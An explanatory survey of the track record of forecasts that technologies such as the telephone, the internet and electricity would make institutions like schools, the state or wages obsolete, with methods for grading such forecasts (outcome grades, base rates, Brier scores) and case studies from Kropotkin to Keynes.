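# Track record of predictions that a technology would make institutions obsolete

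## What does it mean to forecast that an institution will become obsolete?

An obsolescence forecast is a prediction that a technology will leave an institution without a use, so that the institution ends or becomes marginal. For more than a century, people have predicted that film, and later television and computers, would replace schools; that the telegraph or the internet would do away with the state; that electronic money would make central banks unnecessary; and that modern technology would end religion or paid work. People now make similar forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The older forecasts may hint at how such predictions tend to turn out.

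Forecasts that an institution will become obsolete are hard to grade. If someone wrote in 1990 that computers would make schools obsolete, a grader would have to decide what counts as a school, what counts as obsolete, by when it should have happened, and how sure the writer was. Graders who skip these decisions can reach almost any verdict on the same forecast.

### Institutions, organisations and functions

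The economist Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), calls institutions "the rules of the game in a society" and organisations the players. The rules include statutes, constitutions, conventions and codes of conduct, and the ways people enforce them. The players are groups of people with a purpose, such as firms, political parties, regulatory agencies and colleges. North drew the distinction to explain how the rules change. In his account, which he restates in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, organisations initiate changes because their members learn new skills, see new opportunities and then press to alter the rules.

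Not everyone separates organisations from institutions. Geoffrey Hodgson's *What Are Institutions?* (2006) argues that organisations are a special kind of institution, because they have their own rules about who belongs and who is in charge. North more or less accepted this in letters to Hodgson, explaining that he treated organisations as single players only to analyse whole economies. Sociologists routinely apply the word "institution" to governments, universities, hospitals and business corporations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Institutions*. The entry adds that "the institution of government" may mean one particular government, all governments, or government as a type.

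A grader doesn't need to settle the theoretical dispute but should define the terms, because a forecast that "the university" is doomed could refer to a single campus, most campuses, or the whole practice of higher education, and these have very different chances of surviving. An institution is a lasting set of rules and practices that organises part of social life, such as schooling, money or the state. An organisation is a particular body that works within an institution, such as one school or one bank. An institution can survive the failure of an organisation within it, as when a postal company closes but the postal service continues.

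Hodgson warns that an institution may still exist while nobody is using it. The British monarchy, for example, does not cease to exist when the whole royal family is asleep, because its powers remain. Hodgson allows that powers can lapse if they go unused for long enough, and he holds that a law everybody ignores is no longer a rule in any useful sense. A grader therefore has to check both whether the rules still stand and whether people still follow them.

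A function is a job that an institution does for people, and most institutions do several. A school teaches children to read, looks after them while their parents work, and issues certificates that employers rely on. The sociologist Robert Merton treated this as a basic principle of his subject. In a passage that Elwell quotes in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, Merton writes that one item may have many functions, and "so may the same function be diversely fulfilled by alternative items". A machine may therefore take over one of an institution's jobs but not the others, and a job may continue after the institution that did it has gone. Merton also separated functions, which are consequences, from motives, which are what people have in mind. Parents may send a child to school only for the lessons, but the school still frees them to work.

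### Four outcomes

Four grades cover what can happen to an institution after someone has forecast its end:

- Disappeared: the institution has ended and nothing similar does its work.
- Displaced: the main function continues, but different providers or arrangements perform it.
- Reduced: the institution continues with clearly less use, money or authority.
- Persisted: the institution is about as large and important as before, or more so.

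Suppose an evening college in a small town teaches bookkeeping to adults. A university in the capital starts selling a cheaper online course, with enrolment, terms, examinations and a diploma, and within three years the college has lost its students and closed. The college is graded as displaced, because adults in the town still learn bookkeeping but from someone else. Adult education is graded as persisted, because about as many people as before enrol, sit examinations and collect diplomas. If a forecaster had written that online courses would kill the evening college, the forecaster and a critic could agree on every fact and still score the forecast differently. The forecaster could claim a hit, while the critic could call it a miss by taking "the evening college" to mean adult education.

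The grade also depends on how broadly the grader describes the institution's function. Suppose accounting software becomes so good that nobody bothers to learn bookkeeping. Bookkeeping classes then disappear, and so does the function of teaching bookkeeping. But if the grader describes the function as getting the accounts done, it continues, and the right grade is "displaced", because software has replaced trained clerks. There is no neutral way to choose between these descriptions. The least bad rule is to use the function the forecaster was talking about and state it next to the grade.

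Political scientists' terms for institutional change partly overlap with these grades. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four processes. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, people add new rules to old ones, as when a government adds a voucher option to an existing school system. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the surroundings have changed. In conversion, people use the old rules for new purposes. These processes describe how an institution changes, whereas the grades describe where it has ended up. Layering, for instance, could lead to any of the grades except, presumably, a quick disappearance.

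Two of Mahoney and Thelen's examples are useful tests of the grades. Monarchies lost power as parliaments rose, until in many countries only a vestige remained. This is a clear case of "reduced", because the office continues without most of its authority. The YMCA is harder to grade, because over a long period its leaders turned it from a mainly religious mission into a broad community organisation. A grader who counts branches and members will choose "persisted", but one who cares about the religious mission will choose "reduced" or worse. No grade covers an institution that survives by changing its purpose, so the grader has to describe the change in words.

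### Dated, undated and conditional forecasts

A dated forecast gives a time by which an event will happen. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old long-range predictions by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, includes several good examples. One, made in 1972, was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone with the measurement for 2000 can check whether it was right.

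A date doesn't help if the event is vague. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy objects that "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and that the growth of the internet would make the forecast true in a different decade for each. "Obsolete", "replace" and "wither away" are at least as vague. The four grades help somewhat, because a grader can ask which grade the forecaster would have accepted as a success.

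No observation can prove an undated forecast wrong. If the institution still exists after fifty years, the forecaster's defenders can say that the time has not come yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, thinks that well-known pundits have learned to describe a vivid scenario and leave out its conditions, time frame and likelihood, so that nobody can assess their accuracy. He grants that this is quite rational for someone with a reputation to protect. An undated forecast can still be graded if it implies a deadline, as when a writer tells young readers not to train for a trade that is about to vanish. Otherwise, a grader can only record the institution's current state and mark the grade as provisional.

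A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens first. In the oldest example in this field, from Book I of *Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work, like the self-moving statues and tripods of Greek legend. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he writes, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves" ("want" here means "need"). This is also the example people most easily misread, because it can look like an unconditional prediction, made more than two thousand years in advance, that automation would end slavery.

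Aristotle did not predict that self-moving tools would end slavery. His sentence about them begins with "if", and his examples of such tools come from myth. He uses the sentence to explain why a household needs slaves, whom he regards as living tools, since other tools do not move by themselves. In the next part of the book he defends slavery as natural and holds that some people "are marked out for subjection" from birth. He gives no date and no view on whether self-moving tools will ever exist. Later events also give little support to reading the sentence as a prophecy. In the first half of the nineteenth century, mechanised mills in Britain bought much of their cotton from plantations where enslaved people grew it.

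Some arithmetic shows how far a conditional statement can lie from a prediction. Write A for the condition and B for the outcome. The probability of B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, plus the probability that A fails times the probability of B in that case:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Suppose a writer thinks a machine has a 10% chance of ever being built, and that an institution has a 90% chance of ending if it is built and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall probability that the institution ends is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The writer can therefore be confident that the machine would end the institution and still expect the institution to survive. A reader who overlooks the "if" would take the writer's forecast to be 90% instead of 13.5%.

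Conditional forecasts can still be precise. The forecasting site Metaculus builds them from a parent question and a child question. Metaculus' *introducing conditional pairs* gives an example in which the parent is whether the search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, is below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters give one probability for the child if Bing reaches that share (the community's figure was 56%) and another if it does not. Only one of these conditions can occur, so only one of the two probabilities can be tested. Likewise, if the condition in an old forecast never came true, the institution's survival does not count against the forecaster.

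### Base rates, calibration and scores

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the forecast event happened. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to supply that rate. In an invented example, a historian collects forty old forecasts of obsolescence and finds that the institution disappeared or was replaced in four of them, a base rate of 10%. The historian then keeps only the cases in which the new technology could already do the institution's main job more cheaply when the forecast was made. If that leaves eight cases, and the institution disappeared or was replaced in three, the base rate is 37.5%. Both figures are correct, but they give very different starting points for a new forecast. The smaller class may be the better match, but one more success among the eight would raise its rate to 50%. Adding individual organisations to the class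 would probably raise the rate too, because firms often close.

Open Philanthropy's staff often start from a base rate when one is available. But they admit that many of their forecasts are about things with no clear base rate, including some events that have never happened.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Neither a single forecast nor a count of correct forecasts is enough to show whether someone is calibrated. As Open Philanthropy notes, a forecaster who is right half the time should be judged differently if they claimed 90% confidence than if they claimed 50%.

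The usual measure of accuracy for a forecast with a number in it is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that fails to happen, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. A forecaster who gave the same event 10% scores 0.01. Somebody who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, one takes the average.

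In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his original scale runs from 0 to 2 and the 0.64 above would be 1.28. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. For example, someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21 on the single-event scale, compared with a worse 0.30 after exaggerating to 100%.

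Brier's worked example also shows how the score relates to the base rate. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on the single-event scale. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored better, at 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone judge when rain was more likely.

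If one obsolescence forecast in ten comes true, a sceptic who gives every forecast a zero chance gets an average Brier score of 0.10 (0 is perfect), and a forecaster who gives each one a 10% chance gets 0.09. Both scores look excellent, but neither person has shown any ability to identify which institution will become obsolete.

Few of the old forecasts give a numerical probability. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters often didn't say how confident they were, and that those who did tended to use words like "possibly" or "likely", which mean very different probabilities to different people. A grader could assign a probability to such a word afterwards, but the score would then depend as much on the grader's guess as on the forecaster's judgement.

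## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Researchers who grade whole sets of technology forecasts usually find that fewer than half came true. Whole sets are better evidence than famous examples. Most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible are anecdotal, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, with one side listing a few old forecasts that look prescient and the other a few that failed badly. But the percentage for a whole set still depends on who picked the forecasts, who graded them and what counted as correct. Most of the graded forecasts are also about whether an invention would appear, whereas an obsolescence forecast is about what an invention would do to an institution.

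### Inventions and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (George Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period about new technology and its effects with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Because that count includes predictions not yet fulfilled, the share that had come true was presumably lower.

Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. For example, a prediction that television would close the schools could fail even if a prediction that every home would have a television set came true. People who wrote about the telegraph or the internet had to predict only the effects, because the technology already existed.

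Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so the low success rate Wise found is not a reason to bet on the status quo every time.

The best-known graded set of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges from industry and universities score the list independently. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year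 2000”*. The judges gave each item a score from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant that the innovation had materialised, 3 that it might still happen, and 4 and 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

Averaging the judges' scores set a slightly odd standard, because a forecast passed if four judges gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, even though half the panel thought it had not happened yet. The judges also differed widely on how many innovations had occurred. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

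Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while every other field was below about 50%. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated items, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright argues that forecasters about computing could extend a visible trend, because computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. This record supports forecasts about what computers will be able to do much more strongly than forecasts about institutions, since predicting that businesses would all use computers is not the same as predicting how computers would affect them.

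Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident, at least on Muehlhauser's reading. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates in their list. That wording is ambiguous, but they described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so the hundred likelier items should each have had a probability above 83%. If they had given every item a 90% probability, their average Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell whether getting 45% right was a good result.

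Forecasts that name a year have been less accurate at long range. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded forecasts that specific events would happen in specific years. According to the review of earlier work in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), 38–39% succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at eleven years or more. Comparing these rates with Albright's 45% over 33 years is misleading, because Kahn and Wiener's innovations could appear at any time before 2000. Fye et al. also found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take as often as they underestimated it. This gives little support to the common defence that a failed forecast was right but too early.

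### Reformers, journalists and futurists

In 1976, a century after the invention of the telephone, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied forecasts made between 1876 and the Second World War about how the telephone would affect society. He asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. Some look poor in hindsight, including forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime. Journalists and reformers made these forecasts, but the developers of the telephone system and experts in law enforcement did not.

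This fits the idea that people with practical knowledge of a subject make fewer wild claims about it, though one topic is weak evidence. It also suggests why the choice of sources matters so much, since a historian who collected telephone forecasts from newspapers would find them less reliable than would a historian who collected them from telephone companies' correspondence.

The blogger Dan Luu tried to avoid hand-picking forecasters by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Working alone, Luu then graded the predictions that were old and specific enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score, and Jacque Fresco's were mostly about a future too distant to check.

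Kurzweil claims an accuracy of 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, repeating the claim, wrote that 115 of 147 predictions had been correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Diamandis's article cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared and arrived at 7%. Most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from disagreement about what counts as correct.

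A forecast can start from a wrong figure for the present, as one of Luu's examples shows. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's figures, it was growing at the time by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

Since every futurist on the list did badly, Luu added better forecasters from memory, and admits that this method is prone to bias. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. Caplan's record is uninformative in the same way as that of a sceptic who gives every obsolescence forecast a zero chance.

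Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while poor ones apply a few big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but it conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helped. Wise's evidence is better on this point, because Luu chose the successful forecasters knowing they had succeeded.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Expertise may help with some subjects and not others. The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which national borders would change. These forecasts reach 25 years ahead and, unlike most old predictions, include probabilities. However, they are mostly not technology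 forecasts, and none is about the end of the state as an institution.

The researchers left out easy cases, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons. They asked about countries with a present or past nuclear weapons programme, or an obvious capacity to start one, and about disputes and secessions that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine. A country counted as a new nuclear power only if it declared its weapons and carried out at least one verifiable test. A secession counted only if at least one other country recognised it. Over 25 years, the answer was "yes" for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions, so someone who always forecast no change would have been right on 37 and 31 of them respectively.

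Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. On nuclear questions, 96% of the experts' forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%, with the 5-, 10- and 25-year horizons combined, but the study's counts imply that answering "no" every time would have scored 92%. Counting only the changes that happened is a more demanding test. When a country did go nuclear, the experts had given it more than a 50% chance in 51 of 69 forecasts (74%), and the non-experts in 46 of 111 (41%). On border changes, the figures were 37% for experts and 34% for non-experts, so expertise made almost no difference and both groups missed most of the changes.

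*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same team's reply to commentators, reports the chance that forecasters in each group gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 25 years, nuclear experts scored 0.97 and non-experts 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25 years.

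The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that forecasting which countries will build a nuclear bomb differs from forecasting border changes in how regular the causes are. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them, whereas borders change for all sorts of local reasons. Predicting that an institution will become obsolete is probably more like predicting a border change, because a school system or a currency could lose its use in many different ways, and there are few past examples to learn the signs from.

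Long horizons also require some arithmetic that people find hard. If an event has the same chance f in every period, independently of the others, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Most of their forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years raised their estimates for 10 and 25 years by less than compounding requires. Similarly, an institution with a 1% risk of ending each year will probably survive the next year but is more likely than not to end within a century.

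Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance, had only four nuclear experts in 1988, and gave everyone only about a minute per country. Luck could also have changed the result. On average, the experts gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and the team thinks the experts' advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear Iran had set off a chain reaction in the region.

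### How much experts expected the internet to change institutions

In the autumn of 2004, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,286 people with a professional interest in the internet how much it would change eleven institutions or activities. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* gives the wording. Respondents used a scale from 1 ("no change") to 10 ("radical change") to say "how much change you think the internet will bring" in the next decade. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* lists the average ratings:

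| Institution or activity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| News organisations and publishing | 8.46 |
| Education | 7.98 |
| Workplaces | 7.84 |
| Medicine and health care | 7.63 |
| Politics and government | 7.39 |
| Music, literature, drama, film and the arts | 7.18 |
| International relations | 6.74 |
| Military | 6.53 |
| Families | 6.24 |
| Neighbourhoods and communities | 6.16 |
| Religion | 4.69 |

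These ratings measure expected change, not whether an institution would disappear. A school where every pupil has a laptop and every lesson runs through a website has changed a great deal but is still a school. A rating of 8 is compatible with any of the four outcome grades, from "disappeared" to "persisted".

No one can say whether 7.98 was the right number for education, because the survey did not specify what an 8 would look like in 2014. The ranking is easier to test, at least at the top, because newspapers later lost much of their business. One respondent, Jordi Barrat i Esteve, explained the order by saying that institutions that depend on exchanging information would change most, whereas religion is above all personal.

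The respondents were also not a random sample of experts. *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) explains that the organisers searched documents from 1990 to 1995 for people who had made predictions about the internet, and that several hundred of these people took part in the first three surveys. People who publish predictions about a technology probably expect more from it than their colleagues do.

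In written answers to Pew Research Center, some respondents predicted that the internet would make institutions obsolete. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking system, wrote, "The Internet won't be in schools, it will replace schools." The broadcaster Moira Gunn expected it to "break down the significance of the nation/state as we know it today". Others resisted the question. One anonymous respondent said that the internet "does not 'bring' change", because the institutions listed in the question were themselves shaping it.

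Later surveys in the series asked about 2020, and that year Elon and Pew staff reviewed eight of the predictions. They chose the eight themselves and judged them in prose, without a scoring scale. The table summarises Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020).

| Prediction for 2020 | Survey | Response | Situation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Evidence on both sides |
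| Social tolerance has advanced significantly, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Growing worry about online hatred and polarisation |
| Norms stop technology firms from helping governments act against citizens | 2011 | 51% chose this | Did not happen |
| English has displaced some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Doubters somewhat accurate, though English still led online |
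| Virtual or augmented reality is part of ordinary life | 2005–06 and 2007–08 | 56% and 55% agreed | Did not happen on the expected scale |
| Few lines divide working time from personal time | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Largely true, especially during the pandemic |
| Cheap mobile communication is available to anyone anywhere | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, very uneven prices |
| Online cooperation has made institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |

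The question about responsive institutions dates from 2009–10, as stated in the review's fuller account. The 2005–06 date in the review's summary is wrong. Anderson and Rainie ran the survey from 2 December 2009 to 11 January 2010, with 895 respondents. Of these, 72% chose the scenario in the table, and 26% chose one in which institutions mostly kept their twentieth-century ways of dealing with the public.

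The 72% figure is the share of respondents who chose change, not the probability they gave it. They had to pick one of two opposite scenarios, so if all of them had thought the first 55% likely, all would have picked it. Anderson and Rainie say they wrote the pairs mainly to draw out comments, and the comments are more cautious than the votes. Many respondents who chose change doubted that it would come by 2020. In Elon University's *The Internet packs a punch in the evolution of institutions* (2010), the sociologist Barry Wellman wrote, "Institutions know how to protect themselves," and Susan Crawford, who had recently left a post in the Obama administration, predicted that officials would "give lip service to openness" without changing their ways.

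By 2020, the evidence did not clearly support either group of survey respondents. Elon University reports that governments had become more responsive in most countries, while most Americans still doubted that their elected officials listened. Both scenarios in the survey assumed that governments, businesses and charities would still exist, so respondents were not predicting the end of institutions.

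In the scenario that 51% of respondents chose, firms based in democracies would be expected to follow certain norms, and would face significant penalties in other markets if they blocked or monitored protesters for an authoritarian government. This is narrower than a prediction that technology firms would protect users from governments. Another 34% chose the opposite scenario, in which firms made themselves less useful to dissidents and earned money by filtering content for such governments. Elon judged that neither came about. Some companies had helped governments to censor critics, others had given critics an outlet, and governments had shut down the internet 213 times in 33 countries in 2019.

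One respondent to the 2009–10 survey, Stephen Downes, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, rejected both scenarios because they assumed that existing institutions would continue. He predicted that by 2020 society would be "well into the process of replacing industrial-age institutions with information-age ones", and that people would clearly be governing and educating themselves. When Elon University interviewed him in November 2020, he said he had been surprised by how slowly this had happened. He acknowledged that governments and companies were still centrally organised, and now expected the change to take another ten years.

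## Did electricity and automation end wages and prices?

Electricity and automation have not ended wages or prices. Most working-age adults in rich countries still live mainly on their pay and spend it on goods with prices. Many of the forecasters who expected otherwise correctly predicted that cheap power would reach villages and that factories would need far fewer people to make a given amount of goods. But they misjudged how owners would use the machines and how much more people would want to buy. Their predictions about working hours came closest, as hours have fallen a long way since 1900.

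### Small workshops and the electric motor

Although they disagreed about much else, German socialists and orthodox economists in the late nineteenth century both expected small workshops to disappear. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin disagreed. His *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1912) argues that small producers usually failed because they bought materials and sold goods on bad terms, and that big factories were often no better at making things.

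One of Kropotkin's examples was the cutlers of Sheffield, who worked in tiny rented workshops with power from a central engine. He thought that merging them into one big factory might even raise the cost of making a knife. The owner would still earn more, by paying less for iron and coal and finding buyers more easily, but the cutlers could get the same advantages by forming a co-operative.

The remaining argument was that one large steam engine produces power more cheaply than many small ones. Kropotkin replied that a central station could now send electric power to any workshop, and he cited the engineer W. Unwin in support. He concluded that industries "must be scattered all over the world" and that people would divide their time between the field and the workshop. He wrote that this second change "will take place".

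Kropotkin's forecast is easy to oversimplify. He wanted small factories in villages, preferably owned by the village, but he expected ironworks, mines and shipyards to stay large, and machines to replace handwork in plain goods such as cheap cotton. He set no date, and he made the change depend on "a reorganisation of our present conditions", not on electricity alone.

*The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, in Invention & Technology, recounts how several prominent Americans in the 1920s expected electricity to disperse industry. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state's legislature in 1925 that electric power would reverse the growth of mass factory labour and slum cities. The critic Lewis Mumford expected small automated plants in pleasant places. Henry Ford built some, and by 1924 he had 17 men making screws and carburettor parts at a converted flour mill, 150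 women making electrical parts in another village and 350 men making valves in a third. He let workers off for planting and harvest, much as Kropotkin had wanted.

Ford's village plants sent their parts back to his enormous factories at Highland Park and River Rouge. He said the village plants had lower costs, but according to Invention & Technology, they would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects. Electricity also powered lifts and indoor lighting, which made tall buildings practical, and underground railways, which brought more workers into cities. Both large factories and small firms persisted, and Kropotkin was more accurate about small firms than his opponents were.

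Factory owners also took a long time to make good use of electric power. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the change from steam to electricity in American manufacturing from 1880 to 1930. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

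The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Around 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920. In a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, David attributes the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". He also estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

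David's account explains why the gains came late, but it doesn't support the forecast that industry would scatter. Kropotkin had hoped the small motor would save the village workshop. When owners finally reorganised around it, they used it to build better large factories, where people still worked for wages.

### Steinmetz and the co-operative economy

Charles Steinmetz, a socialist who fled Germany in 1888 and became one of the leading engineers at General Electric, thought the growth of the electricity network would bring a socialist economy sooner. According to his biographer Ronald Kline, cited in The Pensive Quill's *Networked socialism back to future* (2016), Steinmetz reasoned that because electricity is hard to store, producers and consumers have to co-ordinate from moment to moment, and that this would compel them to co-operate as the network grew. Cabinet (2006) summarises his view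 as a belief that electric current would drive socialism as steam had driven capitalism.

Steinmetz's own book *America and the New Epoch* (1916) arrives at a similar view by a different argument. Its conclusion, excerpted in Steinmetz Decoded's *Chapter 17*, treats the First World War as a contest between an individualistic era and "the co-operative era of the future". He wrote that European nations were organising their industries co-operatively and would be so much more efficient that America must do the same or cease to be a leading industrial nation. In a passage in Steinmetz Decoded's *Chapter 13*, he proposed building the new government out of the large corporation, which he called "by far the most efficient organization" of the day. The book bases its argument on efficiency and the war, so it is poor evidence that he thought electricity alone would bring socialism.

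The warning about America proved wrong, as the United States kept private competition and remained a leading industrial nation. Steinmetz was right about the physics, since grid operators must match supply to demand continuously. But they have done so within private companies, state utilities and regulated monopolies, and more recently through wholesale markets where the price of power can change every few minutes. Those markets use prices to achieve the coordination that Steinmetz expected to require a co-operative economy.

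Governments paid for a lot of electrification, including in the rural United States during the 1930s. Hundreds of consumer-owned electric co-operatives still operate there, but The Pensive Quill concludes that neither public investment nor public supply brought a co-operative economy closer. Lenin described communism as Soviet power plus electrification. His party abolished most private employment in the Soviet Union through revolution and law, but the state still paid wages and charged prices in roubles.

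### Technocracy and the price system

Steinmetz had also belonged to the Technical Alliance, a group of engineers and other professionals around Howard Scott, who later led the Technocracy movement. Scott wanted engineers to run the economy. Members of the movement forecast that the "price system", their term for distributing goods through money, wages and debt, was about to collapse.

According to LittleSis' *Energy Survey of North America*, Scott told the American Statistical Association in June 1932 that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 and had been falling while production grew. The movement reasoned that if industry needed fewer workers, it would pay less in wages, and people could not buy all that it made. Borrowing could cover the gap for a while. Time's *Technocrats* quotes Scott as putting American debt at $200 billion and saying that claims on the country's productive machinery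 had doubled since 1912. He expected each depression to be worse than the one before. The movement proposed measuring the energy used in production and replacing money with energy certificates issued to everyone.

The forecasts were unusually definite. The pamphlet *Technocracy In Plain Terms* said that the price system "can no longer work on this Continent" and added, "There is no 'out.'" The cover of *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933) offered a choice between thirty million people out of work in 1933 and an income of $20,000 a year for every family.

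Neither happened. About 13 million Americans were unemployed in 1933, roughly a quarter of the labour force. This was a disaster, but less than half the number on the cover. Temple (1944) recalls that public interest faded within months, once people were discussing the New Deal instead. By the time Scott sought attention again in 1942, factories were hiring for the war. American manufacturing employment peaked at more than 19 million in 1979, nearly twice its 1919 level. Wartime officials rationed goods and controlled many prices, but the price system persisted, and they lifted most of the controls soon after the war.

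Scott's group was right that machines were quickly raising output per worker, but it mistook a collapse in spending for proof that the economy could never again employ the laid-off workers.

### How far working hours fell

Other forecasters of the time expected everyone to keep a job but work far fewer hours. In 1923 Steinmetz predicted that by 2023 people would "toil not more than four hours a day, owing to the work of electricity", in the words of a newspaper that WYSU (2023) quotes. In February 1923 the engineer Walter Polakov forecast a two-hour workday, in an article that Gizmodo's *Work Days of Two Hours (1923)* reprints.

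In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That requires growth of about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Keynes thought that people would then have met their basic needs and would choose leisure over more income. They would still want some work to feel useful, but "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough. He called "technological unemployment" "a temporary phase of maladjustment".

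Keynes attached two conditions to his prediction, no important wars and no important increase in population, and neither was met. He was still right about income, which is already four to six times its 1930 level per head in Britain and the United States. But he was wrong about working hours. The fifteen-hour week he predicted would be 780 hours a year, even without holidays. Americans with jobs worked about 2,300 hours a year on average in 1929 and work about 1,800 now, with little change since 1980. Germans average about 1,340, among the lowest of any rich country.

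The fall in working hours looks larger over a whole lifetime. The writer Jason Feifer, defending Steinmetz, cites a 1995 study that found the average British worker's lifetime hours fell 44%, from 124,000 in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. Besides working shorter weeks, people started work later and retired earlier.

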